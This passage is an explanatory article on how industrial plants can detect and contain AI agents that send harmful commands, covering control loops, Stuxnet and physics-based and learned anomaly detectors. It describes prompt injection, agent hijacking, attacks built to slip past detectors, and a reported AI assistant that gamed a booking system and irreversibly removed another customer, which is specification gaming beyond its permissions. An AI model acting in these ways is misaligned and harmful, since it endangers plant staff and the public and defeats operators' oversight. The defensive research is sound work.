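# Industrial control system defences against compromised AI agents

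## How an automated plant is controlled and what a compromised AI agent could send it

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, networks and devices that run a physical process, such as treating water, making chemicals or generating power. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. OT also includes building ventilation, railway signalling and electronic door locks. A wrong command to one of these systems can overflow a tank, ruin a batch of medicine or injure people nearby.

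Engineers have surrounded industrial processes with layers of protection. They designed the oldest layers against faults, such as a sticking valve, and added others after saboteurs began to attack plants through their computers. AI agents, which are programs that choose and take actions on their own to pursue a goal, pose a different problem because an agent with legitimate access to the plant may send commands that no longer serve the people who run it. How well the existing layers would restrain such an agent depends first on how the plant receives commands and what the agent could send.

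### The feedback loop

Most automatic control works by feedback. A sensor measures some property of the process, a controller compares the measurement with its target value, and an actuator (a valve, pump, switch or motor) adjusts the process to move the measurement towards the target. Then the sensor measures again. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a closed loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). In an open loop, equipment runs on established settings whatever the result, and in manual mode people control the process themselves.

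*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) gives each step of the control loop its own symbol. The process has a true physical value *z*, such as the height of the water in a tank, and the sensor reports a value *y*. The controller uses *y* to compute a command *u*, and the actuator turns *u* into a physical change *v*. When the loop works properly, *y* stays close to *z* and *v* follows *u*, but nothing in the loop guarantees either. The controller receives only the sensor's reading, so if a valve jams after a command to close, the controller can detect this only through later readings.

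In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and drives pumps, valves and motors. It repeats a short cycle, usually lasting milliseconds, for as long as it has power. In each cycle it copies the current sensor values into memory, runs its program once on those values, sends the resulting commands to the equipment and handles messages from the network. An instruction from a supervising computer arrives as one of those messages and takes effect in a later cycle.

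The program can be very simple. Urbina and colleagues worked on a room-sized water treatment plant in which one PLC keeps the water close to neutral by adding acid. If the pH reading rises above 7.05, the PLC starts the acid pump; if it falls below 6.95, the PLC stops it. The water responds to the acid only after a delay, so the real pH swings widely even in normal running. Where such on/off switching is too coarse, a PLC can use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which makes the command a sum of three terms:

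command = P × error + I × (error added up over time) + D × (rate at which the error is changing)

The error is the gap between the reading and the setpoint, and engineers tune the constants P, I and D to suit the process. The setpoint is the value, such as a tank level or a temperature, that an operator or another program tells the controller to hold. Anything outside the loop usually steers it by changing this one number, and the loop then moves the process to the new value, whether or not that value is sensible.

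The output of one control loop can serve as the setpoint of another, and a supervisory computer can send setpoints to dozens of PLCs at once. According to NIST, supervisory and lower-level loops both run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. In one layout that NIST describes, a control centre collects data from its remote sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as needed. Between exchanges, the PLC controls the process on its own. Operators and engineers can change the controller's parameters (such as the P, I and D above) and the control program, as well as setpoints.

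Many OT devices are old or short of computing power, and NIST notes that they may lack encryption, error logging and even password protection. A well-formed command that reaches such a device will probably take effect unless something else stops it. Many industrial processes also run continuously, and operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, so they cannot restart the plant whenever they suspect a problem, as an office might restart a server.

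### The levels of a plant network, and where AI sits on them

Engineers commonly describe a plant's network using the Purdue model, which divides it into levels, from the equipment on the factory floor up to the company's business systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level. The table condenses that list. In it, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system oversees scattered sites, such as the pumping stations of a pipeline, from one centre. A distributed control system (DCS) does a similar job within a single site. A historian is a database of past readings.

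| Purdue level | What is there | Uses of AI listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
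| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, historians | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | AI agents and language models for workflow; analysis of OT and IT data; threat detection |

In December 2025, CISA found predictive models, trained on plant data for one narrow purpose, at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically worked at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the plant had exported to them. The list includes no example of a language-model agent sending a command to a PLC, and the agencies advised owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop.

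That distinction has since become less clear. CISA (2026) wrote in May that organisations were increasingly bringing agentic AI into "mission-critical environments". On 25 November 2026 Siemens announced an agent for SIMATIC PCS 7, a DCS common in the chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas industries. The agent explains and checks existing control logic and builds new control modules from engineering data. It assists engineers, and Siemens does not present it as a plant operator. But it produces the control program, which determines more about a process than any setpoint does.

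Research projects differ in how much control they give a language model. The work surveyed in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) includes models that choose control actions directly in buildings, models that coordinate industrial automation from the supervisory level, and assistants that only talk to the operator. Most of these projects demonstrated one task on one plant, and few checked the model's proposals against the plant's dynamics. In the tutorial's own design, the model plans how to recover from a fault but is not authorised to carry out the plan. An agent with standing permission to change setpoints therefore still goes slightly beyond what official guidance recommends.

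### What makes an agent compromised

A compromised agent is an AI agent that has access to a plant but sends it commands that no longer serve the operator. The cause can be an intrusion, manipulated input, or the agent's own misaligned goals.

Intrusion means that somebody takes over the agent or the software around it. The main official treatment is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with CISA and other partners. According to ITPro's summary, *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, whoever takes over an agent with broad access inherits its "excessive privileges". Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* describes one of the agencies' examples, in which an attacker targets an agent that handles a company's purchasing. The attacker gets in through a minor tool connected to the agent, then alters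 contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, while the logs look routine. An attacker could misuse an agent that sends pump commands in the same way, because it also has a trusted identity.

An attacker who can manipulate an agent's input does not need to take the agent over. Language models receive instructions and data alike as text, and can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A plant agent might read work orders, equipment manuals and alarm messages, and any of these could presumably carry such text. CISA lists prompt injection among the risks of AI in OT, and warns that manipulating an AI system's data or models can lead to safety measures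 being bypassed.

Misaligned goals involve no attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The agency calls this specification gaming, where an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. An agent told to cut a water works' electricity bill might also meet that objective in a way its operator did not intend.

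US agencies now formally distinguish between these causes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The definition therefore excludes prompt injection and deliberately planted backdoors, where an adversary gave the instruction. The agencies' examples of possible control incidents include agents that manipulate physical actuators in unauthorised ways.

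Investigators need to know how an agent was compromised, because a stolen account, a poisoned document and a badly trained model need different repairs. The cause matters much less for protecting the equipment, because a valve receives the same message in all three cases and the plant's protective layers act on commands and their effects, without information about motives. Their task is much the same when an agent is merely wrong, for instance because its model is out of date or has invented a reading, although such an agent is not compromised in the sense defined here.

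### How it differs from an outside hacker

Hackers also use AI agents, which is a separate problem. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reported numerous incidents, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which intruders had used agents to automate parts of an attack. The agents made the attacks faster and more numerous, but the attacks used the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities as before. CISA's first recommendations are therefore familiar ways to keep intruders out: exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates promptly, and using login methods that resist phishing.

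A compromised agent already has access to the control system. The operator gave it valid credentials, so a login check that works correctly will let it in. It also knows how the process works, because an agent that supervises part of a plant needs much of the information in the plant's network diagrams, logic diagrams and descriptions of operating sequences. CISA advises plants to protect these documents because they stay useful to attackers for years.

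The agent also sends instructions to equipment such as pumps all day as part of its job, so a command from it is not suspicious in itself, as any command from an unfamiliar computer would be. CISA asks plants to log an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, which lets an investigator establish who sent a command. To judge whether the command was a good one, the investigator also has to understand the process being controlled.

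In these respects, a compromised agent is more like a dishonest or careless employee than any other older threat, though it can act much faster. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### One tank and four commands

Urbina and colleagues point out that an attack on an information system mostly either succeeds or fails, while someone who manipulates a physical process can adjust the damage along a continuous range. This leaves room for subtly harmful commands, which look routine and are within the sender's permissions but cause harm through their timing, their combination with other commands, or their accumulation. For example, stopping a pump may be harmless on an ordinary day but harmful during a storm. Opening a tank's inlet and stopping its outlet are both routine steps, but together they can overfill the tank.

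One example is the first stage of the treatment plant that Urbina and colleagues used. It has a tank of raw water, a valve that lets water in, and a pump that sends it on for filtering. The low level is 0.5 m and the high level is 0.8 m, at which point the PLC closes the inlet valve. The tank overflows at 1.1 m, which is 0.3 m above the normal maximum. Suppose an AI agent supervises this tank from level 2 of the Purdue model. It reads the sensors and is allowed to change the tank's setpoint, open and close the inlet valve, start and stop the pump, and make small adjustments to the acid dosing of the water that leaves the tank. If the agent is compromised, it could send four kinds of command.

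In case A, the tank agent sends a command to equipment outside its task. Further along the plant, a high-pressure pump pushes water through fine membranes to remove dissolved impurities. The agent commands this pump to stop.

In case B, the agent commands its own equipment but sends a wrong value. It sets the tank level to 1.0 m, above the high level of 0.8 m. No water spills at 1.0 m, but two thirds of the margin is gone, and a slow valve or a surge in the supply could use up the rest.

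In case C, the agent sends a permitted command to close the inlet valve. The screen then shows a closed valve and a steady 0.8 m, but water is still coming in. In the symbols above, *v* differs from *u*, and *y* differs from *z*. Failed parts or tampering with the readings could cause this.

In case D every command is permitted and every reading is true. The agent keeps the level between 0.5 m and 0.8 m, but starts and stops the pump far more often than necessary, so the pump wears out early. To avoid this kind of damage, Urbina and colleagues ran their experiments with rapid pump switching in a simulation instead of on their test plant. The agent could also change the acid dosing in steps too small to stand out, so that the water slowly gets worse. In the test plant, a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes.

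### The layers a command meets

Between the agent's decision and lasting damage to the tank or the water, a plant can place several layers of protection. Few plants have all of them. Events brought them forward in a different order from the one in which a command would meet them, which is this:

1. Fixed limits around the AI agent or robot itself. In the design that engineers call runtime assurance, a simple verified component checks each action of the complex controller and takes over when needed.
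2. Limits on commands, or command allowlisting: a device on the network, or the PLC, lets through only those commands that a rule permits.
3. Physics-based anomaly detection, which compares the sensor readings with what a model of the process predicts and raises an alarm when they diverge.
4. Detectors trained on records of the plant's normal running, which raise an alarm when new data depart from the pattern.
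5. The safety instrumented system (SIS): separate sensors, logic and valves or switches that bring the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit.

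## Stuxnet and the checking of sensor readings against physics

Engineers have long compared sensor readings with what physics predicts in order to find faulty equipment. Interest in using the same comparison to detect sabotage grew after Stuxnet, malware built to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while the displays kept showing normal values. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011, concluded that Stuxnet was meant to reprogram PLCs and hide the changes from operators. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Stuxnet altered PLCs only where it recognised one particular control system, so most infections did not change any PLCs.

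### Two attacks on the same machines

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a thin rotor, which can crack if the pressure or the speed is too high. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed Stuxnet's code alongside what was known about the plant and found two separate attacks, one using pressure and the other using speed.

The pressure attack came first. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) dates the oldest known version of the malware to November 2007 at the latest and reports that it closed valves in the enrichment plant. Centrifuges at Natanz broke so often that Iran had built a protection system to isolate failing machines and vent excess gas. Stuxnet took over the PLCs that ran this system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and, while the real pressure rose, played them in a loop to the PLC's own program, the operators' screens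 and the automatic alarms. The PLC's program kept running on this false input, but its commands no longer had any effect. Langner published the finding about false input in November 2010, and Langner (2011) noted that Symantec's updated analysis confirmed it.

The speed attack followed in 2009 and was much simpler. It raised the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for about fifteen minutes. A month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again, passing through speeds at which they vibrate and may break. The attack suspended the PLC's normal program, so the speed values in the PLC's memory stopped updating, and any display that read them would have shown the last normal figure. Rotor speed is constant in normal running, so a frozen number looked right. Most accounts of Stuxnet wrongly say that this attack used a recording.

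The extent of the damage is uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage rate would explain, and named Stuxnet as a possible cause. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many PLCs were infected. He also argues that the attackers held back on purpose. They could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iran had about 5,000 spares for the 4,000 it was running, and its engineers would soon have found the cause. He estimates that shortening the machines' lives instead delayed the programme by two years, about as much as destroying them would have, and left the engineers doubting their own competence.

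That restraint makes Stuxnet relevant to subtly harmful commands, even though its own commands went far outside the normal range. The damage built up over months and looked like poor engineering. Similarly, if an agent started and stopped a pump too often, the pump would appear to have simply worn out.

Langner mentions that Stuxnet could not falsify the sound of the centrifuges. Anybody in the hall without ear protection could have heard 164 of them slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and speed up again, and noticed that the sound did not match the screen. Physics-based anomaly detection automates this kind of comparison, but checks the readings against a calculation of how the process should behave instead of what a person hears.

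### What defenders had assumed

Before Stuxnet, plants relied heavily on isolation. According to Symantec, engineers often programmed PLCs from Windows computers connected to neither the internet nor the company's internal network. Contractors seem to have unknowingly carried Stuxnet across that gap on laptops and USB sticks. Langner writes that people in the industry had worried about insiders for years, but had in mind the few who might turn malicious. He also criticised the advice that followed the attack, which still stressed air gaps (keeping a system physically off other networks), antivirus software and security patches. On the PLCs, Stuxnet used features that the manufacturer had included deliberately, not programming errors, so security patches would not remove them.

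Control engineers had studied automatic fault detection for more than forty years, and many of their methods already compared readings with a model. But *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) points out that they designed these methods for equipment failures and accidents rather than attacks. A failing sensor drifts, sticks or goes silent whether or not its errors look plausible, while an attacker can choose plausible false readings and falsify several at once so that they agree.

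The group's survey for NIST covers later research on water systems, power grids, boilers, chemical plants, insulin pumps and other equipment. These projects all rely on the fact that an attacker who takes over a computer can change the numbers it reports but not the laws of physics. If a valve is open, the tank behind it fills at a calculable rate.

### Predicting the next reading

A detector of this kind needs a model that predicts the next sensor reading. Engineers can derive one from physical equations or fit one to records of the plant, which they call system identification. A water tank is simple enough for the first method. The water that enters, minus the water that leaves, must equal the change in the amount stored:

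Area × dh/dt = Q_in − Q_out

Here *h* is the water level, Area is the area of the tank's base, and Q_in and Q_out are the volumes flowing in and out per second. For a detector that takes one reading a second, the equation becomes:

h(k+1) = h(k) + [Q_in(k) − Q_out(k)] / Area

In the test plant of Urbina and colleagues, the inlet valve and the pump are either on or off, so the controller's commands determine whether each flow is zero or a known constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the tank's base is 1 m² and the inlet delivers half a litre per second. When the pump is off, the level should rise by half a millimetre every second if the valve is open and stay constant if it is closed.

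The tank equation is a small case of the linear state-space model, which control engineers use for processes with many interacting quantities:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + ε(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + D·u(k) + e(k)

The state *x* lists everything about the process that affects its future, including quantities that no sensor measures. The first equation gives the next state as a combination of the present state and the commands *u*. The second gives the sensor readings *y* that the state should produce. *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are tables of constants that describe the particular plant, and ε and *e* stand for random disturbances and sensor noise. For the tank, the state is the water level, *A* and *C* are both 1, and *B* converts the two flows into a change of level. *D* is usually zero, because a command takes time to affect a reading. The detector uses the readings and commands so far to estimate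 the state, moves the estimate forward one step, and calculates the expected next reading.

Some processes need a delay in the model, such as the test plant's acid dosing. In the researchers' first model of this stage, the pH begins to fall 35 steps after the pump starts and begins to rise 20 steps after the pump stops, changing by 0.1 per step in both cases. They built the model by watching the plant and described it as a first attempt, since real pH does not change linearly.

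Where researchers have recorded readings but no commands, they can use an autoregressive model, which predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of the last few:

ŷ(k+1) = α₀ + α₁·y(k) + α₂·y(k−1) + …

This model contains no commands. It can learn that a tank usually fills for ten minutes and then empties, but it has no information about whether the valve is open.

### Testing the residual

The residual is the difference between the observed reading and the predicted one, r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k). It does not stay at zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so the detector needs a rule for when a residual is large enough to matter.

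A stateless test looks at each residual separately. It raises an alarm when the size of the residual, |r(k)|, reaches a threshold τ, and keeps no memory of earlier ones. A stateful test accumulates evidence. The usual version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which starts at S(0) = 0 and applies this rule at every step:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

The detector subtracts the allowance δ from *S* at each step. Engineers set δ a little above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that *S* tends to fall back to zero when nothing is wrong. When *S* exceeds τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets *S* to zero.

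Take a water level in metres, an allowance of 0.002 and a threshold of 0.05. (Urbina and colleagues used this allowance for their tank and this threshold for their pH experiment, so the combination is only an illustration.) Suppose that the reading is always 3 mm away from the prediction, a steady residual of 0.003. Each step adds 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001 to the sum:

| Step | Residual | S |
|---|---|---|
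| 1 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| 51 | 0.003 | 0.051, alarm |

With one reading a second, the alarm comes in under a minute. A stateless test with the same threshold of 0.05 would never raise an alarm for an error of 3 mm, however long it lasted. If a single reading is off by 0.02 and those after it match the prediction exactly, *S* jumps to 0.018 and falls back to zero over the next nine steps without an alarm.

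Urbina and colleagues compared the stateless and stateful tests on real equipment at the pH stage, with both set to a false-alarm probability of 0.01. When they falsified the pH sensor's readings so that the acid pump kept running, both tests raised an alarm. When they kept the pump running while its status showed as off, only the stateful test raised an alarm.

### Measuring what a detector misses

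The stateful test also caught a series of random attacks, but the researchers doubted that any of these good results proved much, because they had not designed any of the attacks to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can keep the false readings close enough to the prediction to avoid raising an alarm. The share of attacks caught, which is the usual score for a detector, is then zero by definition and therefore useless.

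Their alternative is to measure the harm an attacker can still do without being detected. One axis of their graph shows the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, for instance how far the pH can fall in a minute. The other shows the expected time between false alarms. Tightening a detector's threshold reduces the possible deviation but produces more false alarms, so each detector appears as a curve. One detector is better than another if it limits the attacker to a smaller deviation for the same expected time between false alarms.

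The researchers measured false alarms in terms of time rather than as a percentage because a low percentage can still mean frequent false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that makes one decision a second would produce about 86 false alarms a day.

They applied the metric in a working utility, a test plant and a simulation. The utility gives realistic false alarms, but nobody can run test attacks on it. Attacks are easy to run in the simulation, but its noise is invented, so its false alarms are less realistic. The test plant falls between the two on both counts.

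In the test plant, the researchers compared stateless and stateful tests on the raw-water tank. They ran the plant for eight hours without an attack to count false alarms, then evaluated 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. Under the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so tight that false alarms became very frequent. The stateful test could prevent the overflow with one false alarm about every 170 minutes, which the researchers considered tolerable. However, that is eight or nine false alarms a day for one tank, and a plant with a hundred such detectors would have one roughly every two minutes if they all behaved alike.

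The pH stage was harder to model because the chemistry is not linear. The researchers replaced their first model with three more elaborate ones, a larger linear model and two non-linear models, and used the stateful test with each. With the best model, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5, where damage begins, compared with less than three minutes with the other two. None of the models prevented this given enough time. The best model delayed the damage by a couple of minutes, which helps only if something else in the plant reacts in that time.

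The second setting was a large water utility in the United States, where the group recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic between a central computer and 106 PLCs. Of the signals they extracted, 91.5% never changed and only 3.2% varied continuously. Without the operators' help, they could not work out which pump fed which tank, so they fitted autoregressive models to the continuous signals. The stateful test again limited the attacker more. They also found 4,310 significant pairs of signals that rise and fall together, and showed that a model of one signal improved when it included the other. Using pairs this way assumes that the attacker has falsified only one of the two signals.

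The researchers tested actuator tampering on a simulated power grid that must keep its frequency near 60 Hz. The state-space model, which includes commands, limited the deviation about ten times better than the autoregressive model. When the plant's controller used only proportional control, a tampered actuator could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz. When the researchers added the integral term of PID control, the controller gradually pushed the frequency back. The disturbance could still be large for a short time, and in a real grid a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can ruin generators.

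Stateful tests performed better than stateless ones in all three settings, except at a few very tight thresholds in the simulation, where false alarms came every few seconds. Most earlier research had used stateless tests. The survey by Urbina and colleagues suggests that control theorists preferred them because theorems about them are easier to prove.

The defence must also include a response to alarms. In an earlier project, members of the group had the controller ignore its sensors after an alarm and use only the model's estimates. The researchers then had to make sure that doing this after a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe. In 2016 they still listed the response to alarms among the biggest open problems.

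### Physics-based detection since 2016

Other researchers have adopted the idea of ranking detectors by how much harm an attacker can still do. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* reviews several later comparisons of this kind, including one by Umsonst and colleagues based on the worst-case impact of an attack.

The same review describes Mo and Sinopoli's defence against replayed readings. The controller adds a small random variation, called a watermark, to its commands, and the detector checks that the sensors respond to it. An earlier recording contains no response to the current variation, so in principle the method would have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop. It suits processes that stay constant for long periods, where a frozen reading would otherwise go unnoticed. The review notes that an attacker who knows both the commands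 and the plant's dynamics can defeat the method by calculating a convincing response.

Sensor coverage limits these checks in practice, because a model can check a relationship only if the plant has sensors on both sides of it. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues of recorded attacks on the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), the plant that Urbina and colleagues used. Cho and colleagues tested invariants, which are rules that should always hold, such as that water flows when a pump runs. The rules came from an automatic search of records of the plant's normal operation, and they flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks. The missed attacks included some on stages without enough sensors and some that changed readings too little to stand out from noise.

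Normal behaviour also drifts. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five detectors flagged about 80% of normal SWaT readings at a threshold that only 1% of the training data had exceeded. According to *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026), residual tests are still the main way power companies find bad measurements in grid operation, but they lose effectiveness against false readings that agree with the physics of the network.

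For many plants the main obstacle has been the labour of building the model, because an engineer has to write, fit and tune every relationship for the particular plant. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, gave this job to a language model in November. The language model receives a description of the plant and a set of tools for testing ideas on normal data. It proposes a relationship, such as that a pump's flow depends on the pressure difference across it, and the tools measure how well it fits and how many false alarms it causes. After a few dozen rounds the language model submits up to 24 residuals. The finished detector runs without the language model and consists of ordinary formulas that an engineer can read line by line.

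The method was tested on BATADAL, a benchmark of simulated attacks on a water distribution network with seven tanks and eleven pumps. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of alarmed hours in which an attack was under way) with recall (the share of attack hours in which the alarm was on) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the designer, the method scored 0.878, compared with 0.504 for the best of six statistical and machine-learning detectors. Nearly all of the gain was in recall, which rose from 0.349 to 0.874. Four of the seven test attacks hid their effects with replayed or shifted readings. The new detector's alarm was on for between 82% and 99% of each of these four, while none of the other detectors exceeded 36% on any of them.

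Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues explain that water demand and pump switching make every signal in a network vary widely from hour to hour, which hides a moderate falsification. The same falsification stands out in the relationship between two pressures on the same pipe, because that relationship hardly varies. This explanation also accounts for much of the appeal of physics-based detection. When the researchers removed the testing tools and had the model write residuals from the description alone, F1 fell by 0.28, so general knowledge of hydraulics was not enough without data from the plant.

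A design session took just over three minutes. If this holds up on real plants, the effort of modelling will matter much less than it did in 2016. But BATADAL is a simulated network with hourly data, and its attackers were not adapting to this detector, a weakness that Urbina and colleagues also found in their own first results.

### When the plant obeys a harmful command

All of these methods look for a disagreement between commands, readings and physics, but a compromised AI agent may not cause one. The detector takes the command *u* as an input and predicts the plant's response. If the equipment carries out the command and the sensors report the result accurately, the prediction matches the readings and the residual stays near zero.

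In the illustrative tank, the water is at its normal maximum of 0.8 m when the agent opens the inlet valve and stops the pump. The model predicts a rise of half a millimetre per second, and the sensor readings show the same rate. After ten minutes the water reaches 1.1 m and spills over the edge. The CUSUM statistic has not moved, because the model's predictions were accurate throughout.

The survey for NIST gives a precise account of where such a case belongs. It separates attacks by the part of the control loop that has been compromised:

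| Compromised part | What goes wrong | Effect on the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The reading *y* differs from the true value *z* | Usually visible, if the model covers the reading |
| Actuator | The physical action *v* differs from the command *u* | Usually visible in later readings |
| Controller | The command *u* differs from what the correct control rule would give | May be none |

The last column is an inference from how the tests work. According to the survey, a harmful command from the control centre has the same logical form as one from a compromised controller, and a compromised controller could give an attacker practically unlimited control over the plant. An AI agent that supervises a plant is in the same position as the control centre. Yet most of the papers reviewed in the survey assume that the sensors may be compromised, and only a handful assume this of the controller.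 The same nine researchers later published a journal version, *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018).

In Stuxnet's speed attack, the compromised PLC commanded the motor drives to run the rotors too fast, and they did. A detector that received the real commands and the real speeds would probably have found them consistent, but the real speed did not match the one in the PLC's memory. The survey therefore recommends placing monitors on the field network, between the PLC and its equipment, as well as on the supervisory network above it. A monitor on the supervisory network alone relies on the PLC's reported values being correct.

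The same placement helps with an AI agent. If the detector takes its readings directly from the field network, the agent cannot change them by altering the data that passes through supervisory software. A closed valve that still lets water through would leave a residual, whatever the cause. The residual would not show whether a command that was carried out was a good one.

The survey suggests detecting a compromised controller by running a second copy of its control rule. The copy receives the same readings, works out what the command should be and compares it with the command sent. This is easy for a PLC with a fixed on/off rule, like the one that runs the acid pump. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) applies a similar idea to a rare kind of actuator attack that can leave sensor readings looking normal. It runs a model of the plant and its controller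 alongside the real ones and uses the difference between the two controllers' outputs as the residual. The paper proves that under certain conditions this difference shrinks to zero when there is no attack. The proof depends on knowing the control rule exactly.

A language-model agent does not follow a known control law. Its commands may depend on work orders, messages and the wording of its instructions as well as on sensor readings, and it may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions. A second copy of the agent could therefore disagree with the first when nothing is wrong. The two could also agree when both are wrong, since copies of a badly trained model share its faults, and copies that read the same poisoned document may both follow it. Comparison with a known control law still works for the PLCs underneath the agent, but it can confirm only that a PLC is holding the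 setpoint it was given, not that the setpoint was sensible.

Operators can instead write down how the plant normally uses its equipment. Several of the residuals in *PIA* are rules of this type. One rule is that reserve pumps stay off, and two of the test attacks that switched on a reserve pump set off the alarm for their whole duration, although the pumps responded correctly to their commands. Autoregressive models may have a similar advantage by accident. They do not receive the command, so when the plant obeys an unusual one, the sensor readings can still differ from the model's predictions. But an operator may well have installed the agent to run the plant in a new way, for instance by using the reserve pump when electricity is cheap. The alarm would then sound whenever the agent ran the plant that way, until somebody relaxed the rule.

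One attack in the same benchmark resembles the case of an obeyed command. It altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller, so the controller acted on a false value while the level reported to the operators stayed within its normal band. *PIA* raised an alarm for only 19% of the attack's duration, and no other detector did much better.

The survey's remaining suggestion needs no control law. The detector runs its model forward and raises an alarm if the predicted state would cross a safety limit. In the example above, the model that left no residual also predicts the overflow, up to ten minutes before it happens. The detector now checks where a command will take the plant rather than whether the plant is behaving as expected, which is the right check for an agent with valid access. But it works only for limits that somebody has written into it. A limit on the water level would not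 stop the agent from wearing out the pump by switching it too often. An engineer could add limits on pump starts per hour and on the total change in acid dosing, but only for kinds of harm that he or she had thought of in advance.

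## Detectors trained on plant data, and how well they hold up

Detectors trained on plant data use an algorithm to extract the usual patterns from records of normal operation, so they could catch kinds of harm that no engineer wrote a limit for. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur write in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* that these detectors are popular because they are easier and faster to create than detectors based on a plant's physics and design.

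### Three public datasets

Training a detector requires long records of normal operation, and testing it requires records of attacks, which working plants rarely have. Researchers therefore attacked testbeds and published the recordings. The first popular dataset came from SWaT, the water treatment testbed in Singapore where Urbina and colleagues also worked. WADI followed in 2017 and HAI in 2020. The table lists the versions that *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used.

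| Dataset | Plant | Signals | Normal data | Attack data | Share of test data under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Six-stage water treatment testbed | 51 | 7 days | 4 days, 36 attacks | 12.1% |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed that can receive SWaT's treated water | 123 | 14 days | 2 days, about 15 attacks | 5.8% |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water treatment equipment connected to a simulation of power generation | 86 | 4 recordings | 2 recordings, 50 attacks | 4.0% |

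Most of the research uses SWaT. Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, found 70 published detectors that trained on normal data from at least one of these datasets. Of these, 63 used SWaT, 24 used WADI and 6 used HAI. Much of what is known about learned detectors therefore comes from a week and a half of data from one small plant. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) found that almost none of the SWaT papers it reviewed stated which version of the dataset they had used.

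### From normal readings to an alarm

Most of these detectors train only on normal data. *AI-Based Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control and Cyber–Physical Systems* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies and describes this as the most suitable approach for industrial plants, because examples of attacks are so hard to obtain.

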